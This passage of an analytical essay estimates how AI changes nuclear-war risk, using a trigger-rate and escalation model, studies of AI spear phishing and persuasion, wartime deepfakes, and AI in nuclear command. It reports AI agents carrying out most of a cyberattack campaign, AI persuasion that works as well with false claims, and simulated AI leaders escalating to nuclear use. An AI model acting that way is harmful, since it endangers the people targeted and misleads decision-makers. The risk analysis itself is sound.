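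The comparison with competitors is the most contentious. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found it in the safety policies of at least six companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, said they might relax their safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, because the total risk would hardly change. The researchers doubt this, because a criminal may not know about the rival's model, or may do more harm by using both.

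A baseline that includes existing AI can also hide growth in the total risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and recommends fixing a tolerable level of risk before measuring any additions to it. Suppose a military upgrades its warning software ten times, and each upgrade raises the yearly risk of nuclear war by 7% of its previous value. A risk that started at 0.5% a year would almost double, although each upgrade added less than 0.07 percentage points. According to the redundancy argument, the arsenals would be just as dangerous if AI did not exist, so testing it requires the baseline without AI. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a numerical ceiling on the probability of accidental launch, which would also catch such slow growth.

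Some people reject the concept of marginal risk on moral grounds. A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, imagines a careless laboratory with a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. Finding another laboratory that is equally careless would not make this acceptable. That seems right, and it applies to anyone who would justify connecting unreliable AI to a nuclear arsenal by saying the arsenal was already unreliable. But this is an objection to using marginal risk as an excuse. Someone who wants to know how much a restriction on AI would improve safety still has to compare the world with and without it.

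### A model with two factors

Call any event that could set off a chain leading to nuclear use a trigger. A false alarm is one, and so is a forged order. The yearly risk is then roughly:

trigger rate × escalation chance

The trigger rate is the average number of triggers a year, and the escalation chance is the probability that a given trigger ends in nuclear use. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of nuclear uses a year, which, when small, almost equals the probability of at least one. Barrett and colleagues used the same structure for false alarms, but they split the escalation chance into several steps and calculated the risk separately for calm periods and crises.

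AI could raise or lower either factor. It could raise the trigger rate by helping people write convincing fake messages, or lower it by filtering them out. The experts interviewed by Shaw and colleagues disagreed about whether AI would raise or lower the escalation chance. Some hoped that it would make warnings more reliable. One worried that a president might trust a polished briefing written by a language model, assuming that people had already thought carefully about its contents.

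The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two triggers a year is realistic for serious American false alarms in a bad year. Barrett and colleagues assume two threat assessment conferences in each of three years between 1977 and 1983, and none in the other four. The 0.25% chance of escalation is just a convenient figure. The 30-year column uses the earlier formula for cumulative risk and assumes nothing changes over the period.

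| Case | Triggers a year | Escalation chance | Yearly risk | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 0.25% | 0.5% | 14% |
| AI raises the trigger rate by half | 3 | 0.25% | 0.75% | 20% |
| AI also doubles the escalation chance | 3 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 36% |
| AI raises the trigger rate by half but improves warning, halving the escalation chance | 3 | 0.125% | 0.375% | 11% |
| AI improves warning and leaves the trigger rate alone | 2 | 0.125% | 0.25% | 7% |

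Harmful changes to both factors add more risk together than the sum of their separate effects. Raising the trigger rate by half would add 0.25 percentage points a year on its own, and doubling the escalation chance would add 0.5. Together they would add 1 point rather than 0.75, because the extra triggers would also be twice as likely to escalate. Separate studies of phishing and early warning could therefore each be correct, and adding their results would still understate the total.

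AI can also cause more triggers and still reduce the risk, as it does when better warning halves the chance of escalation. Showing that AI could cause a false alarm therefore doesn't show that it adds to the risk. But if AI affected both the trigger rate and the chance of escalation, the critics' figure of zero would be a coincidence. If it raised the trigger rate by half, it would have to cut the chance of escalation by exactly a third to leave the risk unchanged.

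### Why a dangerous arsenal makes AI matter more

In this model, AI usually adds more risk when the existing risk is higher, although critics often treat the existing danger as a reason to worry less about AI. If AI raises the yearly risk by half, it adds 0.5 percentage points to Hellman's estimate of 1% and 0.025 points to the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05%. Over 30 years, the risk would rise from 26% to 36% using Hellman's estimate and from 1.5% to 2.2% using the superforecasters'.

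AI might instead add a fixed number of triggers, not a fixed proportion. The added risk would then depend on the escalation chance but not on how many triggers there were already. One extra trigger a year adds 0.25 percentage points to the yearly risk if the escalation chance is 0.25%, and a tenth of that if the chance is 0.025%. Much of the critics' best evidence, such as the sleeping missile officers and the skipped checks at Minot, is about weak safeguards. If weak safeguards raise the escalation chance, they make every trigger that AI adds more dangerous.

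The critics would be nearly right if the existing risk were as large as 10% a year, which Hellman ruled out as too high. At that rate, nuclear war within 30 years would be 96% likely, and AI that raised the yearly risk to 15% would increase that only to 99%. AI would mostly bring the war forward, cutting the average wait from ten years to less than seven.

### Disarmament and AI safeguards

Two measures are substitutes if adopting one makes the other less useful, and complements if it makes the other more useful. Disarmament and AI safeguards are partial substitutes in this model because the product is zero if either factor is zero. Eliminating the weapons would reduce the chance of escalation to zero, and therefore the total. Eliminating every trigger would also reduce the total to zero.

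AI safeguards can't eliminate every trigger, though, because computer chips fail and research rockets look like missiles whether or not AI exists. Suppose AI has raised the trigger rate from two to three. Perfect safeguards on AI would cut the yearly risk from 0.75% to 0.5%, while disarmament would cut it to zero. This supports the critics' view that the weapons are the bigger problem.

Partial measures on the weapons also reduce what AI safeguards can achieve. If governments halved the escalation chance by taking missiles off alert, the extra trigger would add 0.125 points a year instead of 0.25. The safeguards would still reduce the risk, but by half as much.

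Some measures work better together. A rule that officers must check an AI system's conclusions against the raw sensor data is more useful if they have longer to decide. Limiting what AI adds to the risk can also make nuclear measures easier to adopt. A government that gives up launch on warning relies on its submarines surviving an attack, so it will be more willing to give up that option if AI isn't making the submarines easier to find. The simple formula leaves out these interactions because it treats each measure as a separate change to one factor.

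The risk AI adds depends as much on how long the weapons remain as on the choice of measure. If AI raises the yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.75% and the weapons disappear after ten years, AI adds about 2 percentage points to the total risk over that period. If they disappear after 30 years, it adds about 6. Someone who thinks the two dates equally likely should expect AI to add about 4 points, and safeguards could remove that part of the risk before disarmament. The longer wait currently looks more realistic. Shaw and colleagues estimate that the current programme to modernise American nuclear forces will cost $1.2 trillion to $1.7 trillion over the coming decades, and governments rarely spend that much on weapons they expect to scrap soon.

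### Triggers that are not independent

The simplest version of the model treats triggers as separate accidents that arrive at a steady rate. But a crisis can raise both the trigger rate and the chance of escalation, because forces move around more and officers who expect an attack are more likely to believe one is happening.

American procedures seem to have built in some of this effect. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, cite Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about how likely an attack was. Signs of an attack from any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis the intelligence would already point to an attack, so a false alarm from one faulty sensor could be enough to trigger that warning. NORAD might even have counted a silent sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs could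 have disabled it.

Multiplying averages can understate the risk if triggers are both more frequent and more likely to escalate during crises. Suppose the world is in crisis a tenth of the time. In calm periods there is one trigger a year, with a 0.15% chance of escalation. In crises triggers arrive at a rate of 11 a year, each with a 1.15% chance. The averages over time are the same as in the worked example, two triggers a year and a 0.25% chance of escalation, which imply a yearly risk of 0.5%. The true risk is 1.4%, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the crises. A military that tested an AI warning tool only in peacetime would therefore learn little about how the tool affects most of the risk.

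Deliberate triggers are even less like random accidents. An attacker who finds one route closed will look for another, so a safeguard that would have blocked half of last year's attempts may not halve next year's risk. Shaw and colleagues similarly criticize personnel screening for assuming that the weaknesses of nuclear staff don't depend on what an adversary does. An adversary who uses AI to study thousands of staff at once may create weaknesses that the original screening couldn't have found.

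### Failures with a common cause

Common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards at once, is probably the most serious weakness in any estimate of the chance of escalation.

Suppose a false alarm leads to war only if two checks both fail to expose it, and each check misses 5% of false alarms. If the checks are independent, 0.25% of false alarms will get past both. Now suppose the military installs the same AI software in both checks. The software reduces each check's ordinary misses to 2%, but it has a hidden flaw that makes both checks fail together on 1% of false alarms. Tests of either check alone would show it missing about 3%, an improvement on 5%. Yet about 1.04% of false alarms would now get past both checks, around four times as many as before.

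This is a reason for caution about software that combines satellite and radar data. In November 1979 the sensors could expose the false alarm because they did not depend on the computer displaying the simulated attack. If all the data reached officers through one program, a fault in that program could remove the independent evidence they would need to notice it. A military could use different software for each sensor, but two AI systems trained on similar data may still make the same mistakes. Adding another officer to the chain also does little to catch a system's errors if every officer trusts that system.

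Common causes of failure existed before AI, as the four missed checks at Minot show, and AI could remove some of them. A tool that detected when crews were skipping inspections might have prevented the Minot flight. To know whether AI reduces the risk overall, an analyst would have to test the whole chain of safeguards together, including the people.

### The lack of data

The best public figures for serious American false alarms are more than 40 years old, and analysts have almost no data on the chance that a false alarm escalates. Barrett and colleagues found only one past case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, in which a leader received a serious false warning in a calm period and did not launch. From that case, their formula gives an average chance of one in three that a leader in that position would launch. They had no cases from a crisis, so the average chance for a crisis is one in two.

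These figures rest on very little data. Podvig doubts that the 1995 alarm reached President Yeltsin. If he is right, the incident was less dangerous than people thought, but the formula would lose its only case, and the estimated chance of a launch in a calm period would rise to one in two.

Governments have better information about their own systems, but they may not have a good way to use it. RAND, an American research organisation, reported in 2016 that the United States did not appear to have a consistent method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Performance figures for American nuclear command and control remain classified, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* calls for a method designed for AI in these systems. The method would weigh better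 detection against dangers such as software flaws and people's tendency to trust machines too much.

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concludes that estimates of the overall risk are too uncertain to be clearly useful for policy, but that comparing options can still help with decisions. If an engineer showed that a warning tool halved the chance of escalation, that would be a good reason to install it, whether the chance had been 0.25% or 0.0025%. But a government deciding whether to slow down AI would need to know the absolute amount of risk it avoided, and published estimates of the existing risk vary too widely to calculate this.

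## Chatbots with no connection to weapons control

A chatbot on the public internet can't send a launch order or alter a radar reading. It could contribute to a nuclear war only if a person did something because of what it wrote, such as opening a link, believing a false report or following its advice on building a bomb. People did similar things before chatbots existed, so the added risk depends on whether chatbots make them more common or more dangerous.

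### Phishing the staff

The best measurements are of phishing. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 university employees during a security training programme. The researchers' software searched the web for each person's email address, read the first five pages it found, wrote a short profile and composed an email tailored to that person, a technique called spear phishing. For comparison, the researchers also sent two generic emails, one written by a person and one by AI, and a phishing expert wrote 100 personal emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

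Of the people who received a personal email from the AI, 10.0% clicked on the link. The click rate was 3.7% for generic AI emails, 4.1% for generic human emails, and 24.2% for the expert's personal emails.

AI personalisation less than doubled the click rate in a fairer comparison, where both kinds of email went to people the software had found online. Czybik and colleagues say it almost triples the rate, but most of the generic emails went to people the software had not found, who clicked less and could not be sent personalised emails. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 of the people it had found. Between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the group, with an average of about 6%.

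*AI Goes Phishing*, from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, argues that click rates would be higher in a real attack, because the staff knew a test was coming and the software used small, simple models. But the university's spam filter let all the emails through, which a real attacker couldn't arrange.

AI did better against human experts in a smaller experiment. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 people. Ordinary spam got clicks from 12% of recipients, emails by human experts 54%, emails by AI 54%, and AI emails with some human help 56%. But the experts had a harder job, because they wrote one email for their whole group of about 25 while the AI wrote a different one for each person, according to an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated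 Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The participants had also signed up to receive marketing emails, which probably made them readier to click than a missile officer would be.

A third experiment, with about 9,000 people at another university, also ended in a tie. AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the university worked as well as ones by communications professionals, according to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026). So AI can match people who write one email for many recipients. AI did much worse than an expert who researched each recipient, though the models tested were far weaker than the best ones now available.

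How much a higher click rate helps depends on how many people the attacker can write to, because one click may be enough. The earlier formula for the risk of nuclear use over many years also works here, with recipients in place of years. If each recipient decides independently, the click rates from the Czybik experiment give:

| Email | Click rate | At least one click from 10 people | At least one click from 100 people |
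|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
| Personal, written by AI | 10.0% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| Personal, written by an expert | 24.2% | 94% | over 99.9% |

An attacker who can write to 100 people at a nuclear laboratory hardly needs AI, because even the generic email will almost certainly work. At Oak Ridge in 2011, 11% of the staff who received the fake email clicked, slightly more than the AI's click rate at the university. An attacker who can reach only ten people would do best to hire an expert, who could write all ten emails in just over an hour.

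AI helps most when an attacker wants to fool many people individually, or can't find a skilled writer. Nicholas Carlini's *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025) predicted that phishing would get worse because AI is cheap, even if it never became cleverer than a human attacker. The software in the Czybik experiment wrote 4,010 emails for about $120, or 3 cents each, and got 330 clicks. An expert with a 24.2% click rate would need about 1,360 emails to get as many, which would take 160 hours to write. An intelligence service can easily spare someone for a month, so AI helps it less than it helps a small criminal group.

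Defenders can use AI too. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to pick out suspicious emails, it caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 genuine ones. Eighteen emails are too few to estimate how often it would block genuine mail in everyday use.

### Finding people with nuclear duties

Nuclear staff should be harder to find than university employees, whose names and projects are often online. Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2025 report, and several thought nuclear staff were becoming easier to find. The report contrasts today's missile crews with a military meteorologist posted to Montana in 1969, who hunted his own meat and placed one catalogue order a year. Crews now carry phones whose apps record where they go, and data brokers sell such records.

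The report warns that once an adversary had identified nuclear staff from this data, AI could group them by their weaknesses and approach each one through a personal account that the employer doesn't monitor. One interviewee described "digital decimation", an operation prepared over years that, once activated, would reduce a country's ability to retaliate by 10% or more. That would threaten the "always" side of the always/never dilemma. It could also create the pressure to act early that Andrew Futter worried about, even though it wouldn't launch any weapons itself.

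Interviews are good evidence of which dangers informed people find plausible and how an attack might work, but poor evidence of how likely it is to succeed. Shaw and colleagues report a range of opinions, not a consensus. They also asked about AI together with other technologies, such as commercial satellites, so the interviews can't isolate what AI adds.

Some of the danger predates chatbots. The report cites a 2015 study in which computers used people's social media activity to judge them better than their spouses could. Russia blamed its own soldiers' phones for a Ukrainian missile strike that killed 89 of them on New Year's Day 2023. A language model adds the ability to write a different message to each person in the data. At 3 cents an email, an attacker could spend $3,000 to write to 100,000 people, about as many as the American screening programme covered at its largest. But the attacker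 would first need to know who they were, and the software at the university found nothing online about almost half of the staff.

### Persuading an officer or a leader

People may click on a link out of carelessness, but they have to be convinced before they deliberately help to start a war. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI can change people's minds, in experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

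The AI moved people by about 14 points on average. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8, even though they had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. Professional canvassers managed 7 and ordinary online workers 5. Coaching didn't significantly improve the debaters.

The AI seems to have won by giving people more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. That would be worrying in a crisis, when there is little time to check claims.

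People also act on what a chatbot tells them, at least when the action is easy. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models encourage people to sign real petitions, one of them for nuclear disarmament. In the larger of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Most of the effect came from people who already supported the cause. If the same is true of more serious acts, a chatbot would be more likely to persuade someone already tempted to do something dangerous than to make a loyal officer disloyal.

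These results are a partial reply to Noah Smith's argument that people already talk one another into terrible things. AI is now better than most professional persuaders at changing political opinions and getting small donations. But signing a petition takes a minute and has no consequences for the person who signs. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot can persuade people to do something that might kill millions, and it is hard to see how anyone could test this ethically.

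The conditions of a launch decision would also be different. The typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, twice as long as Blair's timetable allows a president to decide on a launch. Missile crews act on coded orders rather than conversations. Persuasion could matter more in a crisis that lasted weeks, but its effect would have time to fade. When the researchers recontacted participants five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

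### Fabricated media in a crisis

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the best example so far of fabricated media in a conflict between nuclear-armed states. On the night of 7 May, a deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person) showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. It reached prime-time television debates before anyone exposed it, according to The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict*. Its makers seem to have spliced invented material into footage of a real news conference, according to The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK* (2025). Another deepfake showed Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat.

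A fake newspaper page also fooled Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, who told the Senate that the *Daily Telegraph* had called his country's air force "The Undisputed King of the Skies". Geo News' *Fact-Check* confirmed that the newspaper had published no such article. Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* found jumbled text and other signs that AI might have made the page. Dar spoke after a ceasefire had ended the conflict, so his mistake could not have affected the fighting.

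False or unverified claims spread just as far without AI. A clip from a combat video game appeared to show Pakistan shooting down five Indian jets, and Pakistan's defence minister then told CNN the story was "all over social media", according to International Policy Digest. India later admitted it had lost some aircraft, so the claim was partly true even though the clip was fake. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025) found that Indian television channels had presented unverified claims as breaking news.

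How close the fakes came to widening the war is a matter of opinion. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, thinks AI-enabled disinformation could easily have prolonged the conflict, with a direct nuclear confrontation possible. ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* reports that his institute, SIPRI, had already warned that false information and strikes on nuclear-related sites "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis". The head of India's armed forces said they had spent 15% of their time countering fake news. That is a real burden on a military in a crisis, but he was not talking only about AI, and there is no public evidence that either government changed an order because of a deepfake.

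Impostors reached a leader at a much more dangerous moment in November 2022, two weeks before the release of ChatGPT. A missile had landed in a Polish village near the Ukrainian border, and for some hours nobody was sure whether Russia had attacked a NATO country. That night two Russian pranksters got through to Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, by pretending to be the French president. They kept him talking for seven and a half minutes, according to 红星新闻's Chinese news report *两名俄罗斯人冒充乌情报局长，与OpenAI高管对话，大谈提供军事AI可能* (2026). The same pair recently fooled three OpenAI executives who work on national security, without showing their faces. The pranksters said that a Ukrainian official who believed them had arranged nearly everything. A perfect copy of someone's voice would make this sort of trick easier, but arranging the call seems to be the harder part.

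Officials can also receive fakes from their own side. Russian units have used AI video to pretend they had captured Ukrainian towns, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Rydman's Finnish news article *Venäjän joukoissa leviää tekoälyhuijaus, sotilaita lähetetään verilöylyyn* (2026) quotes a Russian war blogger who complains that false reports passed up the chain of command mislead commanders. Soldiers have always exaggerated their successes, but commanders used to be able to ask for a video as proof, and AI makes that check less useful.

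People trust genuine evidence less once they know that convincing fakes are possible. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026), Alimardani and Rigot describe how each side in the Iran war could cast doubt on real events. In a nuclear crisis, a government might dismiss a genuine video of missiles returning to their bases, or a rival leader's public offer to stop. Secure lines between governments would help, because leaders could ask each other directly. In *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, Tucker (2026) reports that an American special operations leader expects such deception to make a large war more likely. That worry is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much the deception raises the risk.

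### Leaders who ask a chatbot for advice

Leaders may also consult a chatbot on their own initiative. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion. Sweden has no nuclear weapons, and his office said he didn't share sensitive information. There is no public case of a leader asking a chatbot what to do in a nuclear crisis, so the only evidence comes from simulations.

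Simulations have produced conflicting results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) summarises earlier research in which language models played the leaders of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, and a few used nuclear weapons. But in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models facing a series of geopolitical choices chose escalation only once in more than 700 decisions. Words such as "crisis" and "diplomacy" seemed to make the models more cautious.

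The set-ups differed, which may explain much of the gap. But researchers have also found that models change their decisions when someone rewords the question or repeats it. A leader who wanted support for an attack could probably get it by asking a few times.

Human advisers can also give leaders dangerous advice. In 1962 many of President Kennedy's advisers at first wanted to bomb the missile sites in Cuba, and he could have acted on that advice without hearing more. One possible difference is that a few companies supply most of the world's chatbots. If leaders on both sides of a crisis consulted the same model, a single flaw could mislead them both. This is speculation for now, and nothing suggests that leaders' private use of chatbots has changed the risk of nuclear war.

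### Helping someone build a weapon

Someone without access to an existing arsenal might ask a chatbot how to build a bomb. A few capable people could design one long before AI. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible.

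Getting the material is much harder. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. A bomb needs uranium with a far higher share of that isotope, or plutonium from a reactor. Raising the share, called enrichment, takes specialised machines, rare skills and usually a government's resources. A chatbot can explain the principle, as an encyclopaedia can, but the user would still need the machines and the uranium.

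Some of the experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed worried that AI could make this step easier by helping engineers avoid dead ends or by supplying practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down. A secret enrichment plant could also be small, because the material for a single bomb takes a small fraction of the enrichment work needed to fuel one large power reactor for a year, which is at least 100,000 units. These worries concern the difficult part of the job, so they deserve more attention than the fear that a chatbot will print a blueprint. But they are predictions from interviews, and the most likely beneficiary would be a government that already had engineers and money.

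In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced a safeguard it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American warheads. The safeguard is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into worrying and harmless ones. The agency knows which questions suggest that someone is trying to build a weapon, but much of that knowledge is secret, and Anthropic could not hand over its customers' conversations, so they worked from a list of warning signs that the agency could share. Anthropic reported about 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

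The work shows that a government and an AI company can agree on what to look for without exposing many secrets, and that both thought the danger worth a modest effort. But the accuracy figure measures how well the program sorts conversations, not how much closer to a bomb a user would get if it failed. Students of reactor physics ask many of the same questions as weapons engineers, but they don't have the engineers' access to enriched uranium.

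### From chatbots to agents

Smith's original argument assumed that language models only produce text, but even the phishing experiments included systems that did more. Heiding and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for information about each target, wrote the email, sent it and recorded who clicked. It could also use the results to improve its next attempt. A person set up the campaign but didn't have to read each email before it went out.

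Attackers have since used agents for much more than email. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

The models then improved quickly. When Carlini wrote about cheap phishing in March 2025, he set aside the possibility of models finding unknown flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, because this ability would so obviously be dangerous. Thirteen months later, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system. Anthropic initially gave access only to organisations that could use the model to repair important software.

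Those repairs should eventually make everyone safer, but some computers will get them later than others. A company can update its web browser overnight, while a military may need months to test a change to an isolated or very old system. Attackers who learn of the flaw can exploit it in the meantime.

It is therefore no longer clear what it means for an AI system to have no connection to nuclear weapons. Claude had no existing connection to the organisations it helped to attack, and reached them over the internet, as a human hacker would. A chatbot with no connection to a nuclear system can affect it only if a person acts. But an agent that can break into computers may not need a person to act on any machine it can reach, including much of a contractor's office network and the accounts on an officer's phone.

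The guarantee is stronger for the launch systems, because they use separate networks. An agent on the internet would probably still need someone to carry infected software onto those networks, as happened with Stuxnet, or to make a mistake during maintenance. So Smith's reasoning still applies to most of the steps needed to launch a missile, but no longer to the offices and suppliers around it. Critics also can't say that the danger of intrusion is unchanged now that one attacker can do work that used to take a team.

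### Scale, cost and simultaneity

The routes differ greatly in how much evidence there is that AI makes them more dangerous.

| Route | What a person has to do | Without AI | Difference that AI makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Click on a link | Generic emails already fool some staff | Much lower cost for thousands of personal emails |
| Persuasion | Act on an argument | Debaters and canvassers change minds | Larger shifts in opinion, with no evidence about dangerous acts |
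| Fabricated media | Believe it before checking | Game footage and hoax calls reach officials | More convincing fakes, with no known effect on a military order |
| Private advice | Follow the advice | Advisers also disagree and make mistakes | Nothing measured |
| Building a bomb | Obtain the material and build it | Physicists designed one from public sources by 1967 | Nothing measured |
| Intrusion by an agent | Choose a target and start the agent | Skilled teams break into networks | Less human labour for each attack |

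The claim that AI adds nothing is more accurate for the last step of bomb-making than for phishing. In the two-factor model, AI would mainly raise the trigger rate by making phishing and intrusion easier. Most of those triggers would be minor, because an attacker with access to an office computer is still far from being able to cause a launch. A false report that reached a leader during a crisis would be rarer but far more likely to lead to escalation.

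AI also makes it easier to do many tasks at once. The university software took about 50 hours to write its 4,010 emails on a single processor, while an expert working by hand would need 468 hours. An attacker who rented 50 processors could finish in about an hour, for roughly the same price as renting one for 50 hours. Human attackers can coordinate too, but they need more people, and each extra person might reveal the plan.

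Speed matters because nuclear safeguards rely on people checking one another. In June 1980, officers could tell that the warnings were false partly because different command posts were seeing different attacks. If a hostile government sent false but consistent reports to hundreds of officers, their families and the press within the same hour, asking a colleague would no longer be an independent check. Radars and satellites would still show officers that there were no missiles. But these sensors can't show whether a rival leader has really ordered an evacuation or a general has really resigned in protest, and leaders may base decisions on that kind of news in a crisis.

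## AI inside nuclear command and in the forces around it

Officers are supposed to rely on AI that their military installs in its own warning centre, so its mistakes can reach them without having to get past a spam filter or a guard. This gives it a much more direct route to a launch than any public chatbot has. But "AI in nuclear command" can mean anything from ordering spare parts to firing missiles, and most of these uses are very unlikely to start a war.

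Anyone who claims a specific link between AI and nuclear war should be able to say what the system does, who acts on its output, and how a mistake could lead that person towards a launch, not just that the Pentagon uses AI. A claim about a program that estimates how confident NORAD's officers should be that a missile is real meets this standard. So does a claim about a surveillance system outside nuclear command, if the system gives another government a reason to fire early.

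### Eight uses of AI in nuclear forces

The experts who met at the Federation of American Scientists in February 2026 divided the uses of AI in nuclear forces into eight functions. They thought AI in weapons research might be fairly safe and AI that helps leaders decide could be extremely risky, but they did not rank all eight. The table orders the functions by how directly a mistake in the riskiest plausible use of each could lead to a launch.

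| Function | What AI might do | What a mistake could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Force direction | Carry out orders, re-aim missiles or, at the extreme, launch by itself | Weapons fire without a human order |
| Decision-making | Recommend options to a president | A president orders a strike on bad advice |
| Situation monitoring | Combine satellite and radar data to detect attacks | Officers report an attack that isn't happening |
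| Communications | Choose routes for messages | A leader mistakes silence for an attack, or an order to stop arrives late |
| Planning | Suggest targets and draft strike plans | A leader picks a plan without understanding what it would destroy |
| Force management | Organise training, supplies and deployments | Crews move real warheads by mistake |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Predict which parts will fail | A weapon or sensor stops working |
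| Research and development | Simulate explosions and ageing warheads | Engineers misjudge a design, with years to notice |

Only force direction could produce a launch that nobody had chosen, and only if a government let the software launch weapons by itself. Most uses in that category are much less dangerous. In a paper for the meeting, Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work for the US Joint Staff, imagined a missile failing as it left its silo. AI could quickly work out whether another missile should cover the same target. Long thought this might let a country keep fewer weapons, but he considered it risky to let software redesign an attack in progress. That software could make a nuclear war worse, but it couldn't start one, because a president would already have ordered the strike.

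Failures in the last three functions mostly threaten the "always" side of the always/never dilemma. For these functions, Long expected AI to be useful at little risk, because looking after missiles is like looking after any large, scattered collection of machines.

A military can also put a tool to a riskier use after installing it. Software that sorts satellite photographs for planners might work so well that the military connects it to the warning system, where its mistakes would matter far more. The Federation of American Scientists wants a new review and new tests before any such change.

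### When AI advises and a person decides

Presidents already use aids to make nuclear decisions, such as the black book of strike plans. Long imagined replacing the book in stages. The first version would put the same pages on a tablet, and later ones would add three-dimensional displays and links to databases. The software would then predict what the president wanted to know, and eventually recommend a course of action with arguments for and against. Long thought each stage might be reasonable but was probably a little riskier than the one before. The president would still make the decision at every stage, but by the last stage software would have selected most of what the president saw.

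Software that filters information can remove the clues people use to catch a false alarm. A program that merged all the data into one picture might have hidden the odd numbers and mismatched screens that helped officers recognize the false alarm in June 1980. The officers could still have asked for the raw data, but only if something had made them suspicious.

People also tend to accept a computer's answer even when they have reasons to doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's software had mistaken the jet for an enemy missile, and a Pentagon review later found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* warns that AI can give commanders an illusion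 of precision and control. Stanislav Petrov may have resisted automation bias in 1983 because he had spent weeks debugging his computer and knew its faults.

Over-trust is especially dangerous with warnings of an attack, because real attacks are so rare. Around 1980, American officers held about 2,500 routine conferences a year to assess possible missile launches. Suppose an AI had made each assessment and wrongly reported an attack once in 10,000 times. It would have raised a false alarm about once every four years. If the chance of a real attack was 1% a year, only about 4% of its attack reports would have been true. Yet after seeing it give thousands of correct answers in a row, the officers would have had good reason to believe the next one.

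AI might also change how long people have to think. If software confirmed a warning two minutes faster, the president could have two more minutes to deliberate, but a military that values speed might launch earlier instead. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that US Air Force and Space Force officials have said they want AI to speed up decisions and send orders quickly. One panellist at the Federation of American Scientists meeting argued that slowness can be useful, because diplomacy with a rival government gives both sides time to calm down.

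### Whether AI could make warnings more reliable

Long was optimistic about AI in early warning. The American system already processes satellite and radar data largely by machine, and he expected the risk of a false alarm from AI to be modest compared with today's risk. Software can compare a new signal with records of thousands of past missile launches faster than an officer can. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* adds that better detection could strengthen deterrence if the military managed the dangers well.

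People under stress can do worse than their machines. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. An AI assistant that pointed out the contradiction might have saved everyone on board.

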